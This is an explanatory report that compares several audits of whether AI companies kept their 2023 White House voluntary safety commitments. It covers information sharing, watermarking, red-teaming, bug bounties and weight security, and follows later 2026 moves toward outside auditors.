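The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments. The firmest part of this commitment is to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, which, in the commitment's wording, "can" help members exchange information about risks. A company could join such a forum without sharing any information, and joining is the only part an outsider can easily check.

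All 16 signatories joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the US government's standards agency set up. Wang and colleagues found no public sign that members used it to share sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to give the institute itself access to new models before and after release.

The Frontier Model Forum was the more promising place for companies to warn one another. Ee and O'Brien noted that it began without three of the first seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members did not sign an agreement on sharing information until March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch. The Forum had spent the previous year working out what companies could share and what legal protections they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Wang and colleagues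 treated membership at the end of 2024 as evidence that companies were sharing information. Some may have been, but the members had not yet signed the agreement designed for this.

Better evidence came in February 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information on vulnerabilities, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. The update did not name the companies that contributed or give any figures, so its description would also fit one active member and several that shared nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for data on how much members use the arrangement. That data would help settle how many members contribute, and it would not reveal the jailbreaks themselves.

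Meta argued that it had met the commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only information that was not already public. The White House text does not state that condition, so it gives Meta's argument some support. But the argument is weak for jailbreaks, because a company can hardly publish a working one before other developers have had time to protect their models.

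### Watermarking and the rest of the societal-risk commitment

Under the watermarking commitment, companies agreed to develop watermarks or provenance systems, which attach a record of a file's origin, for AI-generated audio and images. The mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user. Companies also promised tools for checking whether their own systems had made a piece of content, and agreed to work on common standards. Stein-Perlman's commitments page leaves out the watermarking commitment.

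The watermarking promise does not cover text, content that people can easily tell from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants. A company has to mark content only from systems it introduces after developing its watermarking system, and it has no deadline for developing one. Google built a watermark called SynthID, and OpenAI built a tool for recognising images from its DALL-E 3 model. Wang and colleagues found that Apple had announced plans to label AI-generated images but had given no evidence of doing so by the end of 2024.

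The page also covers only part of the societal-risk commitment. It includes AI safety research but leaves out research on bias and discrimination and the promises to advance privacy and protect children. These omissions fit the site's focus on extreme risks, although when Stein-Perlman announced the page on AI Lab Watch, he also asked readers to tell him about missing commitments that were "otherwise notable".

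Some of the omitted promises would have been hard to judge anyway. Wang and colleagues credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment does not specify what protecting children requires, so a critic could conclude from the same facts that Meta had failed.

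## How other audits judged the same promises

In 2025 Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. Stein-Perlman's verdicts in Transformer named only OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, so the study is the main source on the other 12 companies. It also gave OpenAI's bug bounty full marks, a very different result from Stein-Perlman's.

### How the study scored companies

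The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For the red-teaming commitment, for example, they checked separately whether a company's own staff red-team its models, whether outside experts do, and whether the testing covers every risk on the White House list. They scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. The researchers read blog posts, model cards, policies and research papers, and used the AI search tool Perplexity to find more documents, which they checked themselves. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

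A zero therefore means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They acknowledged that only the public reporting commitment requires companies to publish what they do. They still thought it fair to judge companies on their disclosures, because the promises were public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, which they called substantial agreement. But two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time, so many of the questions had no obvious answer. All four researchers settled the other 117 together, and they attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

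The first seven signatories scored as follows:

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Third-party reporting (bug bounties) | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

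The mean for all 16 companies was about 53%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The study's two versions report slightly different scores. The text of the longer one gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83%, the same as OpenAI, and Google 80%. But its company tables add up to the lower figures above, which also appear in the text of Wang and colleagues' shorter conference version. The overall mean is 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version and the page.

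### What the averages hide

Watermarking has the highest average score of the eight commitments, 92%. The researchers gave full marks by default to half of the signatories, including Anthropic and IBM, because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. The other half averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Weight security has the lowest average, which the conference version gives as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which received all three weight-security points by default because the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. The other 15 companies earned eight points between them, or 16.7% of the possible 48. Adding Palantir's three points raises the average to 22.9%.

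The researchers evidently did not apply this change throughout the study. Both versions still list Palantir among 11 companies with 0% for weight security, and its overall score of 37% would be 47% if it included the three points. Neither average reflects Palantir's situation, since it neither failed to protect a frontier model nor showed that it had protected one. Without Palantir, the other 15 companies average 18% for weight security.

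The study also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average, compared with about 41% for other signatories. The researchers counted membership as evidence on two of the information-sharing questions, which explains part of the gap, but at most 7 of the 33 percentage points. They suspected that the commitments better suited the businesses of the first companies to sign, and most of those companies are Forum members.

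Every question counts equally towards the overall score. Public reporting has seven questions and third-party reporting has two, so a company gains more from a thorough model card than from a good bug bounty. All 16 companies got the point for describing what their models can do. The researchers noted that companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway.

### Where the study and Stein-Perlman agree

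Both audits fault Microsoft and Meta for testing too narrow a range of risks. The study found no evidence that Meta red-teamed its models for self-replication or the effects of tool use, and found that Microsoft's testing framework left out self-replication. Stein-Perlman had named the same gap at both companies. Both findings rest largely on what the companies had not published, so they are not independent. Meta's admission to Transformer that it ran no specific self-replication tests is stronger evidence than either.

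The study extends the criticism to companies Stein-Perlman did not mention here. Amazon disclosed no tests for self-replication or tool use, and Google's report on Gemini did not cover tool use. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every risk. Anthropic's point looks generous, because the reason given for it mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use, and Google was denied the point for omitting tool use.

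The audits also agree on Microsoft's use of outside testers. Stein-Perlman had noted in May 2024 that the company described only plans to expand such testing. The researchers found much the same and gave Microsoft no point. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got that point just for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. This is arguably unfair to Microsoft, since joining one exercise is hardly the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing that the commitment describes.

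The study gave Amazon and Meta no point for reporting the results of adversarial testing, because they described their methods but not the results. Stein-Perlman later made a similar complaint, criticising both companies in 2025 for testing without sharing what they found. Yet the study gave both the separate point for safety evaluations, in Amazon's case because it reported having carried out evaluations on weapons threats. Given his complaint, Stein-Perlman would probably not have accepted that as enough.

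### Why they disagree about OpenAI's bounty

Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI's bounty fell short and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied. In the study, OpenAI and Microsoft scored 100%, while Google and Meta scored 50%.

The commitment explicitly lets companies either create a new reward scheme or widen an existing bounty to cover AI systems, but the study gave one point for each. Google and Meta therefore got only one of the two points, for extending existing programmes. If either option earned full marks, the average for all 16 companies would rise from 34% to 50%. Stein-Perlman's verdict on Google and Meta fits the commitment's text better than the study's score does.

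50% would be a fairer score for OpenAI than 100%. Under the study's criteria, the first point requires a bounty that rewards reports of "model vulnerabilities and safety issues", and a company-wide programme does not count. The only source for both of OpenAI's points is its 2023 announcement of a programme that excluded most problems with its models' output. The second point is defensible because the programme included ChatGPT, but the first is hard to justify.

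The study relied on a source older than Stein-Perlman's interview, so the difference in dates does not explain this disagreement. Dates matter more for Anthropic, which got credit in the study for the jailbreak bounty it opened the month after he spoke to Transformer.

A better explanation is that the researchers looked for any public step towards a promise, while Stein-Perlman also asked whether the step was any good. They deliberately credited companies for helpful steps even when the same company also acted against the promise. This makes it easier to compare 16 companies, but it hides weak or late work. For example, OpenAI's reporting score is based on o1, so it doesn't reflect the 87 days that users waited for GPT-4o's system card.

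Yes-or-no scoring also produced some odd results. Google got the point for reporting its model's limitations because it acknowledged, in a short section at the end of its Gemini report, that the model has some. Cohere got the point for listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's o1 system card discusses several safety problems, but OpenAI did not get the point because the card did not describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

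The two audits also cover different sets of promises. Only 20 of the study's 30 indicators fall under the promises on Stein-Perlman's commitments page, which focuses on extreme risks. On those 20 alone, Anthropic would come first with 95%, ahead of OpenAI with 85%, Google and Microsoft with 70%, Amazon with 65%, Meta with 60% and Inflection with 25%. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for privacy research, education and other promises that the page leaves out. The choice of promises therefore determines which company ranks first, but it doesn't affect the dispute over bounties, which both audits cover.

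Neither audit can show what the commitments changed. The study credited Meta with supporting climate research and education based on two documents from 2022, the year before Meta signed. OpenAI's bounty also came before the commitments. These activities may count towards keeping a promise even though the promise did not cause them.

### What the companies reported about themselves

For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories and asked outside researchers for comment (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). All the companies except Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with hers.

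Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, was one of the outside researchers. She saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products, but she thought they were "nowhere near" good enough on governance or protecting people's rights, and she wanted regulation.

The companies' replies are useful because they may describe work that is not on any website. But companies choose what to mention to a journalist, and short answers leave little to check. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, also asked the first seven companies about their progress. Six gave details, while Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, sent a general statement that the company was continuing its testing and research. Inflection's low score in the study may therefore partly reflect how little it disclosed.

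MLex also quoted Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, as saying that companies had kept their promise to publish a model card with each major new system. The study's findings support him that such reports exist, but much less on their safety content. Only five of the 16 companies published evaluations of severe risks such as weapons, and only five published adversarial testing results. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did both.

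Eight signatories had published or discussed their own progress on the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for rewarding outsiders who found flaws, but did not make clear that its bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers complained that such statements were often very general and came without proof.

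They praised one, a page where Anthropic listed every voluntary commitment it had made and what it had done about each. The page also showed where the White House commitments overlapped with others, such as the G7 countries' code of conduct. They thought every major AI company could keep a similar page, but did not treat Anthropic's as proof that it had kept its promises.

The study does not discuss Anthropic's removal of the White House commitments from its website, which came to light in March 2025. Jack Clark said the commitments still stood, but a company can edit or delete its own account of its promises at any time. Readers therefore need a copy that the company does not control, and Stein-Perlman's commitments page was one.

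### Hidden results and the case for secrecy

Grant Fergusson of EPIC objected that outsiders could see neither the results of red-teaming nor its exact aims. His objection applies to all of these audits, because an auditor who relies on a company's claim to have tested thoroughly can confirm only that the company made that claim.

This objection applies to parts of the study. A company could get the point for internal red-teaming by describing the areas it covered, whether or not the tests were any good. But a separate question about adversarial testing required results, and most companies failed it. Fergusson's complaint was therefore right about most signatories by the end of 2024, though less so about OpenAI and Anthropic.

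Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Disclosure could help someone steal model weights, and the results of a weapons test could show which questions get dangerous answers. Wang and colleagues added that some companies may not be free to disclose what they have shared with governments or with one another.

These reasons justify withholding details, but not saying nothing at all. Meta could say whether it tests for self-replication without helping anyone misuse Llama, and it told a journalist who asked. A company could also publish who tested a model, for how long and in which areas, while keeping the dangerous prompts private. An outside auditor with confidential access could check the details of weight security without publishing them.

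### Making promises that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues ended with three recommendations for future commitments:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should set a specific goal and say what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Fit the company.** Commitments should reflect what each company does, or its place in the AI supply chain. Palantir's promise to protect the weights of frontier models meant little if it did not develop any.
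- **Allow public checks.** Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that sets out what they did for each commitment and what they would not have done otherwise.

In 2024 the White House obtained a separate set of voluntary commitments against AI-made sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

Precise promises are of limited use if companies can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 covers different promises, including those in companies' own safety frameworks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. The White House commitments contain no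 such promise, so this finding doesn't show that any company broke them.

The index also grades quality, which the study mostly does not. Seven outside reviewers used 37 indicators, relying mainly on public information and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. As Axios pointed out, several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, which may make the grades harsher. A C+ in 2026 doesn't contradict 80% for disclosures in 2024, because the two measure very different things.

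The US government has since moved towards outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Of the six companies, all but SpaceX had also signed the 2023 commitments: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first signatories in 2023, are not part of the Accord.

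The Accord at first had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force then met the six companies on 3 December, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company now has until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

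Auditors could examine evidence that companies have good reason not to publish, which neither Stein-Perlman nor Wang and colleagues could do. Stein-Perlman had wanted a commitment of this kind in 2024. But each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too critical, and the public will learn only what the company or the auditor decides to publish. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The auditors' task is to monitor model safety in general, not to check the 2023 promises one by one.

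Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the Accord binding. That could affect the 2023 commitments, which last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. Binding rules on controls and audits would overlap with the promises on testing and security, but hardly with those on watermarking or research into discrimination, so companies and their critics could disagree about whether the 2023 commitments had ended.
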